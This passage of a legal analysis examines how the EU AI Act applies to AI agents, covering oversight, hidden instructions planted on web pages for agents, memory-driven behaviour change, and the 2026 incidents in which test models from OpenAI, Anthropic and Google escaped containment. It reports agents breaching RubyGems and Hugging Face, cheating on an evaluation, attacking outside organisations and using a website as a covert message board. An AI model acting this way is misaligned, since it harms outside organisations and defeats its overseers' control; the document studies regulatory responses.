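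Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, but only risks that they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Much of what goes wrong with an agent depends on the tools and permissions that the deployer grants, and the Act places much lighter obligations on deployers.

### Human oversight

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these requirements assume people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and undo what it has done. An agent may take hundreds of steps while its overseer reads the first one. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has specified its triggers in advance, and people can restore an earlier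 state only if it still exists. If the screening agent has emailed 400 rejections, the employer can stop the agent but cannot take back the emails that applicants have read.

They also find a mismatch between the two companies' duties. The provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, but the deployer's duty to follow the instructions does not, in their view, clearly extend to setting up complex oversight. That is debatable where the instructions are specific, since an employer that ignores "a person must approve every rejection before it goes out" is plainly not following them.

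Such an approval step would also meet much of the objection about irreversible actions, because a person would have to approve the email before it goes out. It would make the agent less autonomous, and Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that oversight can undermine the reason for using an agent. That loss of autonomy may be acceptable for a system that decides who gets a job interview. Article 14 fits badly with agents that nobody can supervise, but lawmakers may not have wanted those agents to screen job applicants.

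### Misuse, privacy and equity

On misuse, Gardhouse and Oueslati object that Article 15 lists familiar attacks, such as tampering with training data, but not the hidden instructions that attackers place on web pages for agents to read. This reading seems too strict, because the list includes inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake, which describes a hidden instruction fairly well. The general duty to resist attacks is also broader than the list. The objection is stronger for attacks whose steps each look harmless and do damage only in combination.

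The privacy problem is more fundamental. Article 10 requires providers to govern the data they use to train and test a system, including by recording the original purpose of collecting any personal data. An agent gathers much of its data later, during use, and may carry it from one setting to another. For example, an assistant booking a medical appointment needs the user's medical history but does not need to share the user's bank details. The GDPR still applies to such transfers, but Article 10 does little to prevent them.

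The Act's main tool for equity is the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which certain deployers must examine who might be harmed by a high-risk system before they use it. Most private employers do not have to carry one out, so the screening agent would usually not need one. Deployers that are subject to the duty must also update the assessment when circumstances change, but an agent's behaviour may shift without anyone noticing.

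### Agents whose behaviour changes in use

*AI Agents Under EU Law* develops this last problem. A provider has to repeat its conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. In ordinary software, such changes come in updates from the provider, but an agent with memory can change without an update. For example, the screening agent might learn from a manager's corrections to favour applicants from certain universities.

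If the provider anticipated that kind of learning and can trace it, the original assessment may still cover the agent. If the provider cannot trace the change, it cannot tell whether the agent still complies or needs a new assessment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* therefore concludes that high-risk agents with untraceable changes in behaviour cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. On this reading, the Act covers such agents, and a provider could not lawfully sell them for high-risk uses once the duties apply. The paper advises providers to start by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects.

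### Why The Future Society argues both sides

Gardhouse and Oueslati both work at The Future Society, and Oueslati co-wrote *Ahead of the Curve*, so one organisation has supplied both the best-known answer to the claim and much of the best criticism of the Act. The positions are compatible. The 2025 report argued that the Act applies to agents, and the 2026 article builds on its analysis of the definitions. Criticising Article 14 as a poor rule for high-risk agents also assumes that it applies to them. The report itself questioned how well the Act fits agents, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* quotes its prediction that the technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Because of the overlap, though, the two works are not independent evidence that the Act covers agents.

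Besides guidance from the AI Office, Gardhouse and Oueslati want technical standards that explicitly deal with agents. The standards are meant to turn general duties, such as those in Articles 14 and 15, into specifications that providers can follow. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one standard by then, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

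## Agents that escape during testing

Most duties in the Act begin when a company supplies a model or system to someone else. In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were still testing got into other organisations' systems, which raised the question of whether the Act applies during testing.

### The incidents

In the earliest known case, OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, a public registry from which programmers download Ruby code, in May. The registry accepted no new accounts for four days from 12 May, and its operators had to delete over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI's role became public only in September, when independent security researchers described it. The company said its agents had been doing harmless tasks and collecting public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit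 security flaws.

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that the breach came from its own agents. The agents were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased OpenAI model during an internal evaluation, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they were trying to cheat on that evaluation.

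Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations. ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August. In September Google announced a similar incident, in which a Gemini model entered three companies' systems.

### What OpenAI reported

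OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no report on RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. OpenAI also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Anthropic seems to have given at least informal notice. In *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before they became public.

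OpenAI was not clearly required to report the RubyGems incident. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The definition in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The registry reopened after four days, so the disruption was not irreversible. The clean-up might count as harm to property, but someone would have to argue that the harm was serious.

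Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly, since it reported only the most serious of its known incidents. Signatories to the Code of Practice, including OpenAI, have promised to report cyber incidents, which may go beyond what the Act requires. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Herbosch and Hannes Bastians argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

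OpenAI's report on Hugging Face does not settle whether the Act covers testing. A company may report an incident to be safe, and the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### The exclusions in Article 2

Article 2 contains two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company has developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. This exemption is little help to OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop their main models to sell them.

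Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, also reads this exemption narrowly. The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which treats scientific research as small-scale work under controlled conditions and puts work aimed at a product in a separate category. Training a small model to misbehave in order to study its misbehaviour would qualify as scientific research. A security test of a commercial model probably would not, and conditions are no longer controlled once the model's agents are on the servers of someone outside the test. Pistillo admits that the comparison has limits, since research at the Large Hadron Collider is scientific but enormous in scale.

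Article 2(8) is the more important exclusion. It exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before the company places it on the market or puts it into service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions.

Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check whether the system complies with the Act. For example, a company does this when it tries out its CV-screening agent on real applicants for a month. OpenAI and Anthropic meant their tests to stay contained, so the exception for real-world testing does not cover those tests, even though the agents reached the real world. Still, the exception suggests that lawmakers were unwilling to exempt tests that can harm outsiders, and a court might take that into account.

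Articles 3(9) to 3(11) define the other key terms. "Placing on the market" means making a model or system available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. "Putting into service" applies only to systems, not models. It means supplying a system for first use in the EU for its intended purpose, either to a deployer or for the provider's own use.

The words "own use" could bring some models under the Act before they go on sale. AI companies often use new models before releasing them, and OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months. Pistillo argues that a company puts an agent into service when it gives the agent to its own staff in the EU. Under recital 97, the agent's underlying model then also counts as placed on the market. If OpenAI's engineers in Dublin had already been using the unreleased model for their daily work, OpenAI could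 not easily claim that it was still only testing the model. Pistillo nevertheless calls the Act's application to internal use an open question.

### Whether an escape brings the Act into play

Barry Scannell of William Fry bases his objection on these definitions. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he told Euronews that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent enters service by escaping from a test, and that the law was not written with such escapes in mind. He is right about the wording. A company supplies a product by choice, so an agent that escapes from a test has not been supplied.

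The European Commission states on its website that the Act does not apply to research, development and prototyping before release. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official considered that the Hugging Face breach met that condition, and Euronews noted that the breach had affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

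The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act but gives it no legal basis for doing so. Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, does not say that the Act starts to apply when a test affects the EU market. The official's phrase is closer to Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk partly by its significant impact on that market. A better argument may therefore be that the breach is evidence that the company failed to manage its model's risks.

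The Commission has made a similar argument. It told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks apply throughout a model's life, which it says begins with the main training run. Article 55 supports this, because the risks it covers include those from a model's development, and a duty to manage those risks would achieve little if it began only after development ended.

But Article 55 binds providers of GPAI models, and Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of those models any used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 adds that the obligations apply once a model is on the market. Both passages fit the Commission's view if a provider that releases a model must then answer for how it managed the risks from the start. They are much harder to reconcile with imposing duties on the provider of a model that is never released.

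Gianmarco Gori, the legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the difficulty arises because the Act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market and putting them into service. He said that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". He compared the Act with the Product Liability Directive, which lets a manufacturer argue in its defence that it lost control of a product unwillingly. For AI, Gori asks whether a company should only have to say that it did not want the escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. The second approach seems better suited to agents, because almost no company would want its agent to escape.

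### Whether release matters

According to Euronews, lawyers contest the Commission's power to investigate because the incidents happened before the models were on the EU market. Only one of the two OpenAI models seems to have been off the market at the time. Arnold and Llerena describe only the second model as unreleased, and Stan calls GPT-5.6 Sol a flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, its July tests took place after it went on the market, and Article 2(8) does not exempt them.

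OpenAI's duties under Article 55 would then have applied to Sol, whether or not the agents built for the test counted as a system in service. Scannell's objection would fail on this point even without the Commission's wider theory. The same reasoning would apply to Anthropic if the Claude model in its tests was already on sale in the EU.

The unreleased model is the hard case. Under Recital 25, the testing exclusion does not affect the duty to comply once a product of that testing is on the market. If OpenAI put the model on the EU market in the autumn, it would therefore need a risk assessment, and an adequate one could hardly leave out that the model had taken part in a break-in. It is less clear that the release would also make OpenAI's conduct in July unlawful retroactively. When an incident happens, a company has to know whether it must report it, which is impossible if the answer depends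 on a decision the company has not yet made.

Under Scannell's reading, the Act would not apply to the model at all if OpenAI never released it. That would be odd, because the Act would then exempt the models that a company considers too dangerous to sell. The Commission's reading avoids this, but the text of Article 2 does not support it well enough. Lawmakers could solve the problem by amending Article 2(8) so that the exclusion ends when a test affects outside systems.

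### Who enforces the Act, and with what

The AI Office supervises GPAI models, and national authorities supervise most AI systems. If a start-up in Ghent builds an agent on OpenAI's model, a Belgian authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. If OpenAI sells an agent built on its own model, the AI Office generally supervises both under Article 75. The AI Office would therefore handle the summer's incidents even if the agents counted as systems in service, because OpenAI and Anthropic had built them on their own models.

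Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, according to Stan. Fortune (2026) reports that the office may also interview company staff. The office can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The maximum fine for a model provider is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Article 101 allows fines for breaching the main duties and for giving the AI Office incomplete or misleading answers.

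Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Fortune reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Either figure is small for an office that may have to examine every large developer's most advanced models. Brando Benifei, an MEP who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers but needs more political backing, resources and technical expertise.

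The power to recall a model is of little use if the model was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, thinks the power is also weak against released models, because a provider can say it has shut down the model in question and now uses another. He would prefer that regulators spell out what they can require to prevent the next incident, which might include limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. Such a measure would apply to the testing itself, so its legality would depend on how the dispute over Article 2(8) is resolved.

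The timing of the known OpenAI and Anthropic incidents could cause another difficulty. They happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaching duties that already applied. The companies may argue that the Commission cannot punish them for what they did in May or July. A failure that continued into August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that nobody corrected, would be easier to pursue.

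### From questions to formal proceedings

The Commission had sent its first formal requests for information by 21 September, and they went to more than the two companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said they went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The Commission asked about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, and about external evaluation and monitoring after release.

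OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent each company its own request, Euronews reported on 14 October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Commission spokesperson's description of the questions. They covered the number of incidents, where the EU was affected, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

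The questions about risk assessment and safety practices would be useful under either legal theory. The answers could show whether the companies neglected their duties for models already on sale, which would be a safer legal basis for Commission action than the escapes. In an open letter in November, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

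On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

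As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or found that either company broke the Act. If it fines one of them, that company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which could then rule on how far Article 2(8) extends.
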